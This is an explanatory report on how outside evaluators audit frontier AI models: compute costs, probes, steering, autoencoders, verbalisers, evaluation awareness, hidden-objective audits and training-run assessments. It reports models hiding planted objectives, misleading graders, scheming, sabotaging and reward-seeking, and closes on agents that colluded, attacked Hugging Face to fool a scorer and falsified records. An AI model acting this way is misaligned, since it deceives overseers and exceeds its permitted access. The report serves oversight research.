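Epoch AI estimates that xAI used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train Grok 4. That is about 40,000 times as much as the reinforcement learning example and 17 million times as much as the supervised one. An evaluator can therefore do serious fine-tuning with a tiny fraction of the compute needed to train a frontier model.

Matching all of a developer's reinforcement learning would take far more compute. Even if only a tenth of Grok 4's training compute went to reinforcement learning, that would be about 4,000 times the compute in the example. An evaluator doesn't need that much to find out whether a model can be made to write working malware. But a test the size of the example can't show what another full round of the developer's training would produce, or what a rival company could do with stolen weights. Developers plan such rounds and have the chips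 for them, so they have a large advantage over outsiders on these questions.

### What computing power cannot buy

Even with plenty of chips, an evaluator can't fine-tune a model without access to its weights. This access can be through a controlled interface, which *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) calls "de facto white-box" access. Kane and colleagues suggest that the fine-tuning services some companies already sell could, with some changes, support their kind of audit. But developers have reason to be careful. Charnock and colleagues point out that evaluators who can fine-tune a model may learn how to get harmful abilities out of it, and that attackers could use this knowledge if it leaked.

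Outsiders already do this work on models whose weights anyone can download. In October 2026 the UK AI Security Institute published a study of open-weight protein models whose developers had removed dangerous material from the pretraining data. The filtering worked, but fine-tuning could undermine it. Outsiders have also been free to repeat the gpt-oss experiments since August 2025, though without OpenAI's training software or private data.

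The software matters because bad training can damage a model, and an evaluator may then conclude that the model lacks an ability it had before the training. OpenAI used the same software on gpt-oss as on its own reasoning models, because that software adds skills while preserving the model's ability to reason. Even so, after the outside review, the team checked its settings with other OpenAI researchers and changed some of them. An outsider working on an unfamiliar model can't get this kind of advice unless the developer helps.

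Good tasks are also scarce. For one of the biology tests of gpt-oss, scientists with doctorates wrote out procedures they had used in the laboratory and changed them so that the answers weren't online. This produced 52 usable protocols, and 12 more experts then answered questions about them to set a human baseline. Training takes many more examples than a test like this. Outsiders are not always at a disadvantage in writing them, since SecureBio knows more about virology than most AI companies do, and government institutes can draw on classified expertise. But if no human can do a task, nobody can write example answers for it, and the evaluator has to rely on reinforcement learning. This works only if the model can't fool the grader and succeeds at least occasionally. If the run fails, the evaluator can't tell from the score alone whether the model lacked the ability or the training failed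 to bring it out, and may have to examine the model's internals for signs of it.

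## Examining a model's internals, and the compute this takes

When a model fails a test even after further training, an evaluator can still examine its activations. A language model processes text in layers, and for every token, each layer produces a list of numbers, called an activation vector, and passes it to the next layer. In a model with 60 layers and vectors of 10,000 numbers, processing 1,000 tokens produces 600 million numbers. These numbers can contain information about the text, or about the model's next step, that never appears in the answer.

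The numbers are hard to interpret one at a time. Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope* (2024) explains that each position in the network responds to many unrelated ideas, rather than to just one as researchers once hoped. An idea usually corresponds to a direction, meaning a pattern across all 10,000 numbers. Most methods of examining internals look for these directions.

### Probes and steering

A probe looks for one idea that the evaluator has chosen in advance. Suppose the evaluator wants to know whether a model recognises tests. The evaluator runs some obvious tests and some ordinary conversations through the model and records the activation vector x at one layer. Training then finds weights w and a constant b so that

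score = w · x + b

is high for the tests and low for the conversations. (The dot means multiplying each number in x by its own weight and adding up the results.) The evaluator can then apply the probe to new text. A common problem is that the probe learns some other difference between the two sets, such as the stiff wording of exam questions.

Steering changes the activations as well as reading them. Anthropic's researchers took prompts stating that the model was undergoing testing, and matched prompts without that statement, and calculated the difference v between their activations. They then added a multiple of it while the model was working:

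x′ = x + αv

A positive α pushes the model towards treating its situation as a test, and a negative α pushes it away. If the model's behaviour changes, the direction probably influences what the model does, which a probe can't show. But a large enough push in any direction will disrupt a model, so a careful experimenter also tries a random vector of the same size for comparison.

Tlaie and Farrell say that probes, steering and sparse autoencoders are possible with some forms of grey-box access, provided the evaluator can reach the relevant layers. A probe requires only a copy of the activations, while steering also requires the developer to let the evaluator change them as the model runs.

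### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that finds many directions at once, without anyone telling it what to look for. It converts the activation vector x into a much longer list f of feature strengths, almost all of them zero, and then tries to rebuild x from the few that remain:

f = σ(W₁x + b₁)

x̂ = W₂f + b₂

Here W₁, W₂, b₁ and b₂ are numbers learned in training, and σ sets weak features to zero. Training minimises the error in the rebuilt vector x̂ plus a penalty λ for each active feature:

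|x − x̂|² + λ × (number of active features)

The penalty reflects the fact that a model uses only a few of its ideas at any moment. In Google DeepMind's example, a question about Einstein should activate the idea of relativity but not eggs, and a question about omelettes should do the opposite. Researchers then have to work out what each feature means by reading the passages that activate it most. One feature in Google's Gemma 2 model responded to idioms.

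To train an autoencoder, an evaluator needs activations from billions of tokens of varied text. The trained autoencoder can easily miss ideas that are rare in that text. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) also note in *Gemma Scope 2* that researchers have not agreed on a reliable way to measure an autoencoder's quality.

### Putting activations into words

In May 2026 Anthropic published *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026), which presents a method for describing activations in ordinary English. The method trains two modified copies of a model together. One copy, the verbaliser, receives a single activation vector in place of a word and writes a few short paragraphs about it. The other, the reconstructor, predicts the vector from those paragraphs alone. Reinforcement learning rewards the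 verbaliser when the prediction is close to the original. On a scale where 0 means guessing the average vector and 1 means a perfect copy, the trained pairs scored 0.6 to 0.8.

This reward doesn't require the paragraphs to be true, or even readable. To keep them readable, the researchers first trained both copies on summaries written by another Claude model, and penalised the verbaliser for drifting too far from its starting point.

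Some of the descriptions clearly relate to what the model does next. When Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", the description at the end of that line mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse in the description, used the reconstructor to turn both versions into vectors, and steered the model with the difference. The model then ended the couplet with "mouse" or "house" about half the time. In a more worrying case, Claude Mythos Preview was instructed not to use macros, but it used one anyway and set a variable stating that it hadn't. The descriptions presented the variable as a trick to mislead a grader, but the model's visible output never mentioned this.

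The standard method starts from copies of the model, so an outsider needs either the weights or a developer willing to do the training. A related tool, the activation oracle, answers specific questions about an activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that rewording a question could change their oracles' scores by about 10%, and that the oracles sometimes gave confident but made-up answers.

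### Evaluation awareness and the argument for white-box access

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that someone is testing it. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, good test results are weak evidence of how it will behave with customers.

Apollo Research's *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) argued that evaluators can give stronger assurances if they know why a model behaved well. In May 2026, Apollo and AVERI, an institute that works on AI auditing, made the argument more urgently in *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access to Maintain State of the Art*. The paper begins with cases where a model's chain of thought includes speculation that the model might be in a test. Developers' system cards report this for Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Meta's Muse Spark.

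Apollo and OpenAI edited the reasoning of OpenAI's o3 to test whether its thoughts about being in a test affect its behaviour. The rate of covert misbehaviour rose from 13.2% to 24.2% when they removed such thoughts, and fell from 24.5% to 18.6% when they inserted them.

A model can also recognise a test without mentioning it. Anthropic used probes and a verbaliser on Mythos Preview and found unspoken awareness at a rate of 6.5%, compared with 0.8% for spoken awareness. An evaluator who could read only the chain of thought would have missed most of this awareness. Apollo Research concludes that evaluators must assume evaluation awareness affects every black-box result. It asks for access to the raw chain of thought, fine-tuning, versions of the model with fewer safeguards, and activations. If a developer steers its model to make it less aware of tests, outside evaluators should be able to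 do the same. More generally, they should get any kind of access that the developer's own evaluators used, unless the developer can show that outsiders don't need it.

The request for equal access is easier to defend than the claim that awareness affects every black-box result. When Anthropic steered Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview away from recognising tests, some kinds of misbehaviour increased, as also happened with Opus 4.7. An evaluator who can't steer the model has to rely on the unsteered test, which Anthropic itself didn't consider sufficient. But the o3 experiment required only editing the model's reasoning text, so it doesn't by itself justify full white-box access. The case for access to activations depends mostly on awareness that the model doesn't put into words.

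The best public evidence that models can be aware of being tested without saying so comes from Fraser-Taliente and colleagues. They generated descriptions for 50 random tokens in each transcript and counted the transcript as aware if any description clearly referred to a test. Only 4% of ordinary coding sessions met this standard, and those were conversations about designing evaluations. The rate was above 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those 10 the model never mentioned a test. The rate also changed as expected when the researchers steered the model towards or away from awareness.

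However, in a test of whether the model would blackmail an engineer, the measure showed less awareness than the model had openly expressed. The 50 random tokens mostly missed the short passage where the model expressed it, and even the descriptions of neighbouring tokens didn't mention it. The researchers therefore recommend using the measure only to compare tests with each other.

Evaluators can also address evaluation awareness without examining a model's internals, by making tests more realistic or by asking the model afterwards whether the conversation was a test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues rewrote the prompts of 11 evaluations to look like ordinary requests, and measured awareness fell or stayed the same in all of them. But they needed access to activations to check whether the rewriting had worked. Asking the model takes less compute, but a deceptive model could lie, and an honest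 one might realise it was a test only when asked.

### Are these methods reliable enough?

Even with full access to activations, an evaluator may not be able to settle a safety claim. The verbalisers' descriptions often contain made-up claims. For a text about Korean historical records, one description named a source that the text never mentioned. Themes are more often right than details, and a claim that recurs across several tokens is more likely to be true. Anyone can check a claim about the text by reading it, but nobody can check a claim about the model's beliefs in the same way.

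*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tested how well a reader can tell a true account of an activation from a false one, using descriptions from 40 conversations. The reader chose the true account in all 320 comparisons with accounts of other activations, but in only 56% to 64% of comparisons with fluent accounts of the same activation that contained one to four false claims (guessing would give 50%). This is probably because training rewards a description for distinguishing one activation from another. Training doesn't penalise the verbaliser for a false detail if the reconstructor can still identify the right vector.

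Researchers disagree about whether more training makes false or unsupported claims more common. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat. Chen (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, found that unsupported details increased under the standard method, even as the descriptions became more useful for predicting behaviour. Chen proposed a different reward that limits the increase. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, had another AI model reward true claims and penalise false ones. Accuracy improved substantially when they did this at the end of training, but the descriptions became vague and full of hedges when they did it throughout.

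Safety claims also tend to concern what a model would do in other circumstances, such as when nobody is testing it. Bazzani and Mossing cite a study by Karvonen and colleagues that tested methods of predicting whether a change to the prompt would alter a model's behaviour. Several methods that use activations, including verbalisers, did no better than reading the transcript. This is a serious problem for using internals to predict behaviour outside tests, but less of one for steering, where the evaluator changes the model's internal state and observes the result.

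Bazzani and Mossing did find one clear benefit of examining a model's internals. The small open-weight model Qwen3-8B could guess a writer's native language, or the period of a book, more accurately from descriptions of its own activations than from the text. So the activations contained information that the model couldn't report when asked. But the much stronger Claude Opus 4.8 was more accurate still using only the text. For some questions, then, an outsider with a strong model to read transcripts may not need the internals.

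For now, these methods are better at raising a concern than at ruling one out. For example, an early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The descriptions showed it treating the user as a Russian speaker long before it switched languages. This led Anthropic's researchers to look for and find training examples in which someone had translated only the prompt into English. An outsider with the same descriptions but no access to the training data would have had a good hypothesis but no way to confirm it. Descriptions that showed nothing unusual would have proved little, because some of what a model computes may be impossible for it to put into words.

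### The model with a hidden objective

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) planted an objective in a model at Anthropic and tested whether auditors could discover it. They trained the model to do whatever it believed a reward model would score highly. A reward model is a program that grades a model's answers during training, in place of human judges, and it can make systematic errors that the model can exploit.

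The researchers planted the objective in two stages. First they trained the model on invented documents about a fictional Oxford study that listed 52 biases reward models supposedly share. These ranged from harmless ones, such as a preference for recipes that include chocolate, to harmful ones, such as a dislike of advice to see a doctor. They then trained the model to exploit 47 of the biases and to conceal this. The model also exploited the remaining five, which suggests that it had learned the general objective and not just 47 separate habits.

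Four teams investigated the model without knowing its objective or how the researchers had trained it. Three had the weights and the training data, and all three found the objective. Their methods included sparse autoencoders, attempts to provoke revealing behaviour, and searches of the training data. The fourth team had only API access to the model and no training data, and did not find the objective.

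This result, which people often cite in favour of white-box access, doesn't separate the value of the weights from the value of the data, because the successful teams had both. Only one team was in the other condition, so differences in skill or luck could also have affected the result. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe access to the training data as crucial to success in the earlier work on this model. If so, a team with the weights but no data might also have failed.

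### Later auditing experiments

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues investigated this question by giving an AI agent different combinations of tools and asking it to audit a variant of the same model. To succeed, the agent had to discover that the model knew it was exploiting errors in reward models. Agents with a verbaliser sometimes succeeded without being given any training data. Typically, the agent got the model to put chocolate in a recipe and then found descriptions that linked this to known biases of reward models.

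Sparse autoencoders trained on general text did not reliably help. They had features for individual habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but not for the idea of a reward-model bias. An earlier study by Bricken and colleagues found that agents could succeed with an autoencoder whose training text included the invented documents, so the autoencoder may have helped partly as a complicated way of searching those documents.

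Agents that could search only the pretraining data found the Oxford documents almost immediately, and the verbaliser gave them no further advantage. They did better than agents that could also search the data from later training, because those agents mostly looked in the wrong place.

These results come from the company that developed the verbaliser, and an AI model graded the agents' reports. The researchers also changed the grading rules from the earlier study to give more credit to evidence from internals. They had a reasonable argument for the change and checked the grader against 22 reports they had marked themselves, but an independent repeat would be useful.

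Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) ran a broader comparison in *AuditBench*, and methods that used no activations did better. They planted 14 behaviours, such as flattery or secret loyalty to a country, in versions of the open-weight model Llama 3.3 70B and trained the models not to confess. They planted each behaviour in two ways and trained against confession in two ways, which produced 56 models. An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and could make ten guesses per attempt.

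| Tools added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| A second AI model writes many prompts for the target to continue as plain text | 58.0% |
| A second AI model sets up conversations, and the target writes the user's next message | 53.2% |
| A second AI model writes the openings of answers, which the target must continue | 51.6% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

Other white-box tools did better than honesty steering. On the easier models, which learned their planted behaviour from documents describing it, the agent's success rate averaged 46.9% with white-box tools and 40.2% without them. Sparse autoencoders made little difference on any type of model. Sheshadri and colleagues found that the agent could fail even when a tool returned good evidence, because it didn't use the tool enough or couldn't pick out the useful part. A human interpretability researcher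 might have done better with the same output.

The three best tools are all black-box in the usual sense, but the evaluator can't use them through an ordinary chat window, because they require control over how the developer's software formats the conversation. Even with that control, most of the improvement came from the easier models. It largely disappeared on models that had learned the behaviour from example conversations and had the stronger training against confession.

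*How to train your model organism* (2026) suggests why black-box methods sometimes do well. The researchers planted biases in models that answered clinical questions and gave an auditing agent black-box and white-box tools. Black-box audits succeeded more often when the model mentioned the bias in its reasoning (a correlation of 0.79). Better questions may not be enough if a model rarely puts the evidence into words, which fits Apollo's concern about unspoken awareness. None of these experiments shows how well either kind of tool would work on a frontier model with a hidden objective that nobody planted.

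### The compute for sparse autoencoders

Take a model with 60 layers and activation vectors of 10,000 numbers. An evaluator wants an autoencoder with a million features for every layer and trains each one on 8 billion tokens. Converting a vector of 10,000 numbers into a million feature strengths takes 10,000 × 1,000,000 = 10 billion parameters, and converting it back takes another 10 billion. By the usual rule of six FLOP per parameter per token, the compute is

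6 × (20 billion) × (8 billion) ≈ 9.6 × 10²⁰ FLOP per layer

or about 6 × 10²² for all 60 layers. At the speed assumed earlier for fine-tuning, 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP a second, this takes 40,000 GPU-hours and costs about $120,000 at $3 an hour. It is about five times the compute of the reinforcement learning example in the previous section, but less than one eight-thousandth of Epoch AI's estimate for training Grok 4.

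The autoencoders also need activations to train on. If each number takes two bytes, storing them takes

60 × (8 billion) × 10,000 × 2 bytes ≈ 10 petabytes

or 10,000 terabytes. Producing them is cheap by comparison. Running a model with 50 billion active parameters over 8 billion tokens takes 8 × 10²⁰ FLOP, little more than 1% of the training compute. An evaluator without the disks could therefore produce the activations during training, but would have to produce them again for every new attempt. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, found it much cheaper to store them, at least with Google's equipment.

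Gemma Scope, Google's set of autoencoders for its Gemma 2 models, provides a check on the estimate. Lieberum and colleagues report using over 20% of GPT-3's training compute. OpenAI trained GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, on about 300 billion tokens, which took 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP by the same rule. A fifth of this is 6.3 × 10²² FLOP, almost the same as the figure in the example. Lieberum and colleagues also stored about 20 pebibytes (22 petabytes) of activations, using four bytes per number instead of two.

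The match is partly a coincidence. The Gemma 2 models are much smaller than the one in the example, and most of their autoencoders have far fewer than a million features. But Google's researchers trained autoencoders at three places in each layer of the two smaller models, with several versions of each using different penalties, for a total of over 2,000. An evaluator who wanted three places and five versions for the model in the example would need 15 times the compute, or 600,000 GPU-hours. But the estimate includes computation for every feature, and only about a hundred are active for a typical token, so software that skips the inactive ones could reduce the compute considerably.

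Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025) was larger than its predecessor. It reports about 110 petabytes of stored data and more than a trillion trained parameters, compared with 1.2 trillion in the example, and covers five models with up to 27 billion parameters. Even so, according to McDougall and colleagues, Google trained autoencoders with a million features at only four layers of each model. The largest autoencoders trained for all layers had about 256,000 features.

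### Cheaper options

The probe in the table uses 10,000 labelled texts of 1,000 tokens each and one vector per text at every layer. An evaluator can save most of the compute by using only a few layers, as Google did.

| Work | FLOP | GPU-hours | Storage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoders for 60 layers | 6 × 10²² | 40,000 | 10 petabytes |
| Autoencoders for four layers | 4 × 10²¹ | 2,700 | 640 terabytes |
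| Autoencoder for one layer | 1 × 10²¹ | 670 | 160 terabytes |
| Probes for 60 layers | 1 × 10¹⁸ | Less than 1 | 12 gigabytes |

Training autoencoders on 200 chips takes more than eight days for all 60 layers and about 13 hours for four layers. Only the smaller job fits into the three or four working days that evaluators have sometimes had with a new model.

The risk is choosing the wrong layers. In the model with the hidden objective, a verbaliser trained on a layer just before the middle produced descriptions mentioning reward models. Descriptions from one trained on a layer two-thirds of the way through the model mentioned specific biases but not the idea that connected them. An evaluator who had studied only the later layer might have reported a few biases without finding their cause.

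Running a probe takes almost no compute, but someone has to write or find labelled examples to train it, and it can't reveal a problem nobody thought to look for. Probes are therefore good for checking a developer's specific claim, such as that its model rarely recognises when it is being tested, but poor for open-ended searches.

Training a verbaliser can take less compute than training a full set of autoencoders. For Gemma 3 27B, the reinforcement learning took 16 chips a day and a half, or about 580 GPU-hours, and a frontier model would need more. An evaluator may be able to reuse a verbaliser on later versions of a model. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) found that a verbaliser still worked after light fine-tuning of the original model, with a noticeable loss of quality only for the largest model they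 tried.

Using the verbaliser takes the most compute. It writes about 500 tokens for each activation, so describing every token of a reinforcement learning run would mean generating about 500 times as much text as the run itself. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider this impractical beyond about 10,000 tokens, even in a single transcript. Bazzani and Mossing reduced the number of descriptions by averaging activations over neighbouring tokens, but this diluted information that appeared at only one point in the text.

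An evaluator could avoid nearly all of these costs by using the developer's own autoencoders, verbalisers and steering vectors. It could then reproduce the developer's results and try the tools on conversations the developer hadn't considered. But it wouldn't have a second method. If the developer trained its autoencoder on text that rarely mentioned some idea, or trained its verbaliser at an unhelpful layer, the evaluator would miss the same things the developer did. NRC reviewers had a similar problem when they ran NuScale's own reactor model. A developer could also give outsiders a weaker version of a tool, and the outsiders might not notice.

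Evaluators can recover some independence by testing the tools. They could ask the developer to fine-tune behaviours of the evaluators' choosing into copies of the model, then see whether the tools find those behaviours. They can practise this on open-weight models first. If they also have access to activations, they can train their own probes on their own examples for the few findings that matter most to the safety case. The computing for this costs a few dollars.

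## Checking claims about how a model was trained

An outsider with only the finished model could not have confirmed why an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 answered English prompts in Russian, because the evidence was in the training data. It is even harder for an outsider to confirm that nothing went wrong in training, because a model can behave well for a bad reason.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) mentions a game-playing program that researchers rewarded for collecting a coin, but that learned to run to the right instead. If the coin is always on the right, running right and going for the coin look the same and earn the same reward. Similarly, a language model can learn reward-seeking, which means doing whatever it believes its grader will score highly. As long as the grader rewards what the developer wants, nobody can tell this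 model from one that follows the developer's intentions.

### Which records bear on which claims

To check a developer's claim that training did not reward cheating, an assessor needs the reward definitions, which are the programs or instructions that score the model's attempts. These show what the developer meant to reward. The assessor also needs the attempts themselves, called rollouts, and their scores, because a grader can reward things its designers never thought of.

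A model may do well on a test because its developer trained it to do so. John Steidley, chief of staff at Palisade Research, gives the example of a test of whether a model resists being shut down. According to TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI accoglie sei valutatori di Apollo Research*, only someone with the training data and evaluation logs can establish whether that happened with a given test.

An assessor with a series of checkpoints can also find roughly when a bad tendency began and look at what the developer had just added to the training. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that OpenAI found one such tendency in GPT-5.6 Sol, which started during its training to leave instructions advising future versions of itself to hide mistakes from the user.

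| Claim | Records needed | What may still be unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Training did not reward the behaviour | Reward definitions, rollouts with scores | Which rewards affected the model most |
| The data did not teach it | Fine-tuning datasets, RL environments | Whether the model picked it up from many weak hints |
| It began at a certain point | Checkpoints, warnings raised during training | What caused it |
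| A fix removed it | Log of interventions, checkpoints from before and after | Whether it would return in a situation nobody tried |

Developers already keep some of these records. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes tracking warnings of misaligned behaviour from one training step to the next and using them to decide whether to continue or modify a run. If the number of warnings falls, an assessor who sees only the counts can't tell whether the model is behaving better or has learned to avoid whatever sets the warnings off.

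### Apollo's proposal and METR's

In July 2026, Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* proposed that outsiders examine the training that follows pretraining as a standard part of AI safety. Apollo is mainly worried about scheming, in which a model pursues its own goals and hides this from its developers. It argues that a scheming model can escape detection only if it chooses its moments well enough to never do anything flagrant while people are watching, and if people can't understand its reasoning well enough to predict what it would do in other circumstances.

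Both could be true of the finished model but not of an earlier checkpoint, which might still be clumsy or reason openly. Apollo says it is very uncertain about this but considers it likely. Examining checkpoints wouldn't help if a model's scheming were undetectable throughout training.

Apollo has also argued for embedding evaluators with an employee's level of access, including to unfavourable records that a developer might want to hide. TecnoAndroid reports that many researchers, including Apollo's, believe outside observers inside OpenAI could have prevented its agents' attack on the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026. OpenAI's own staff did not prevent it, so outsiders would have helped only if they had looked for different things or raised the alarm sooner.

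In October 2026, METR proposed a broader alignment assessment to try to establish the worst that a developer's agents might plausibly do. According to Mother Jones, METR wants assessors to have about as much access to code and infrastructure, including the training code, as an employee studying similar questions. OpenAI has since agreed to let METR study misaligned behaviour in its largest RL run so far. METR can choose what to look for in that run, but thezvi notes that OpenAI acknowledges this is narrower than what METR proposed.

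### What an assessor would do during a run

Before a run starts, an assessor could read the reward definitions and try to get a high score without doing the task. This requires programming skill and some ingenuity, and it can reveal faults in the grader that the model might otherwise learn to exploit.

Once the training run is under way, the assessor tests checkpoints. Apollo thinks developers should immediately try a version in which the assessor supplies a fixed set of tests, and the developer runs them and returns the rollouts. Letting the assessor query the checkpoints directly is more useful, because they can then follow up on anything odd. Either way, the assessor needs the raw chain of thought. Apollo would concentrate on signs of scheming, such as a model behaving well to avoid being changed by training. It is less concerned about a tendency such as ignoring instructions, which may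 come and go for ordinary reasons.

These tests can show that a checkpoint would game its training, but not that it did so on the tasks it was trained on. If it did, training may have repeatedly rewarded it for scheming. To find out, the assessor has to inspect the training data and rollouts and know how the developer used them. In one common kind of reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task several times, and training reinforces the attempts that score above the group's average. Suppose that, of four attempts, one succeeds honestly and scores 1, two fail and score 0, and one cheats.

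| What the developer's software does with the cheating attempt | Average score | Effect on cheating |
|---|---|---|
| Gives it 1 | 0.5 | Encouraged, at 0.5 above average |
| Gives it 0 | 0.25 | Discouraged, at 0.25 below average |
| Discards it | 0.33 for the other three | No direct effect |

The text of the cheating attempt is the same in all three cases, so an assessor who had the text but didn't know how the software treated it could easily draw the wrong conclusion. This is why Apollo lists the training objective, the size of the groups and how bad attempts are treated among the things an assessor must know.

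A training run usually produces too many rollouts for an assessor to read. If an assessor reads 3,000 chosen at random and finds no cheating, they can be 95% confident that the rate is below about one in 1,000. In a run with a million rollouts, that allows for up to about 1,000 cases. An AI classifier can scan every rollout, but most of those it flags may be harmless. Suppose 100 of the million rollouts contain the behaviour, and the classifier catches 90% of these but also flags 1% of the harmless ones. It returns 90 real cases mixed with about 10,000 false ones, so the assessor needs a second, more careful pass.

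The developer will usually intervene during the run. If the model has started cheating, for example, the developer might repair the faulty grader and restart from an earlier checkpoint, or leave the grader alone and add training examples of honest behaviour. Apollo wants developers to log the problems they notice and how they respond, and to share the log with assessors. Each change may be sensible, but a developer who keeps changing the training until the warnings stop is in effect selecting for a model that doesn't set off warnings. Apollo is most worried about this happening with the chain of thought. If a developer repeatedly responds to alarming reasoning by training on nicer-looking reasoning, the model may learn only to make its reasoning look nicer. Apollo admits that nobody yet knows how much of this is acceptable.

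Even with all these records, an assessor may know that a tendency appeared after a change but not whether the change caused it. According to The Decoder's summary, METR's July 2026 list of what investigators need after an incident includes complete transcripts, interviews with staff, and the ability to run the models involved and to run classifiers over training data. For more thorough investigations, METR suggests ablations, in which researchers remove part of the training data and see whether the behaviour still develops. Repeating a whole frontier run without some of its data would cost about as much as the original, so an assessor would more realistically ask the developer to restart training from a checkpoint just before the tendency appeared.

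### Did anti-scheming training remove the problem or hide it?

Apollo and OpenAI have studied training together more than once. In 2025 they tried to reduce "covert actions", in which a model deliberately withholds or distorts information relevant to its task. They trained versions of o3 and o4-mini to read a set of rules against scheming and reason about them before acting. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) reports that the rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini. The Decoder's *Study cautions that monitoring chains of thought soon may no longer ensure* says the tests covered 26 setups and went well beyond the situations used in training.

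Part of the roughly thirtyfold reduction may have come from the models recognising tests, though a developer could have published it as proof that the fix worked. The trained models mentioned more often that they might be in a test, and editing o3's reasoning had shown that such thoughts make covert actions rarer. Some models cited the rules correctly while breaking them, and others misquoted the rules to justify what they did.

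The researchers also trained a model to have a hidden goal of sabotaging a hypothetical "GPT-5", then gave it the anti-scheming training. The sabotage disappeared from ordinary tests but came back under adversarial prompts. The researchers could tell that the training had hidden the goal because they had planted it. In a real run, an assessor wouldn't know what to look for and would have to compare how checkpoints from before and after the fix behave under many kinds of pressure.

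In another experiment, researchers took a safety-trained model and trained it further for performance alone. Its deceptive actions increased again. A record of a successful fix partway through a run is therefore weak evidence about the finished model, so an assessor needs to know what the developer did afterwards.

### How reward-seeking grew as training continued

*Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) describes experimental RL models that reasoned about what the grader wanted and searched for files with names like "grader.py". Such reasoning suggests that beliefs about the grader influenced the models' behavior, but a model can mention the grader without acting on it, and can also be influenced by beliefs it never mentions.

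In 2026 Højmark and colleagues, from Apollo and OpenAI, found a way to measure the influence directly. They took checkpoints from a run that trained o3 for capability, without safety training, and fine-tuned two copies of a checkpoint on invented documents. In one copy's documents, the grader rewards completing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. The other copy's documents swapped these two preferences. The researchers then gave both copies tasks that the models could complete only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor.

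They used documents because a model might not believe such an odd claim in a prompt, or might recognise it as a test. When only a copy's beliefs about the grader and the leadership change, the size of any change in its behaviour shows how much those beliefs matter.

| Checkpoint | Breaks promise when it believes the grader rewards completion | Breaks promise when it believes the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
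|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The differences are more informative than the rates themselves. Fine-tuning on either set of documents made the early checkpoint break its promise much less often, probably because all the documents discussed honesty.

The researchers repeated the comparison with harmless choices of programming style, such as single or double quotation marks. Across 14 coding evaluations, each with about 1,800 samples per comparison, the average preference for the grader's style rose during the run, although the trend was stronger in some evaluations than in others. This increase was largely specific to the grader, rather than a result of later checkpoints learning more from documents in general. When the documents set two other authorities against each other, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, the effect stayed flat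 or changed comparatively little.

They also tested two versions of gpt-oss-120b. The average shift towards the grader's preferences was 33 percentage points in the ordinary version and 86 points in one trained in how to cheat on tests. The much higher reading on a model with a known problem is a good sign that the method measures something real.

The finding about promises compares only two checkpoints, and neither had safety training, so it doesn't establish how the released o3 would behave. But discovering the change from 16 points to 78 required checkpoints from the run and the ability to fine-tune them. Nobody could have discovered it by studying the finished model, and a simple search for worrying sentences in the chain of thought would have been less convincing.

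The study is good evidence that people from an outside organisation can help find a fault in a frontier training run. It is weaker evidence that they can do so alone, because they worked with OpenAI's researchers and used checkpoints from OpenAI's run.

### Six days at OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face while OpenAI was running them on ExploitGym, a set of hacking tasks. Two METR employees, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra, then investigated the agents' behaviour with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit. They published their findings in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

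The investigators originally had two days at OpenAI. After they pointed out gaps in their data, OpenAI invited them back twice, for a total of six days. They spoke with nine OpenAI researchers in some depth and received about 1,300 transcripts that included the raw chain of thought, along with more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged.

Many of the transcripts were millions of tokens long. If the average was 3 million, the whole set contained 3.9 billion tokens, or about 3 billion words. A person reading 250 words a minute for 2,000 hours a year would take about a century to read it all. The investigators relied on AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol and used about $400,000 of free credits. OpenAI eventually let them process 400 million tokens a minute, fast enough to go through the whole set in about ten minutes.

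The investigators found that about 1,200 agents, which should have been isolated from each other, had communicated through a shared message board. About 700 joined the attack. Some of the hacking tasks were impossible because of mistakes in the benchmark, and agents given these tasks looked for ways to fool the automated scorer. This led to the attack, which seemed to be mainly an attempt to learn how the scorer worked rather than to steal answers. The agents believed the scorer would check how they had obtained their answers, but the investigators understood that OpenAI had not implemented such a check.

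Some of the agents had experimented with falsifying their own records. The investigators estimated that about 7% of the transcripts contained small falsifications. They found no sign of larger ones but couldn't rule them out. This is a problem for any assessment based on rollouts, because the model under investigation may have altered the evidence.

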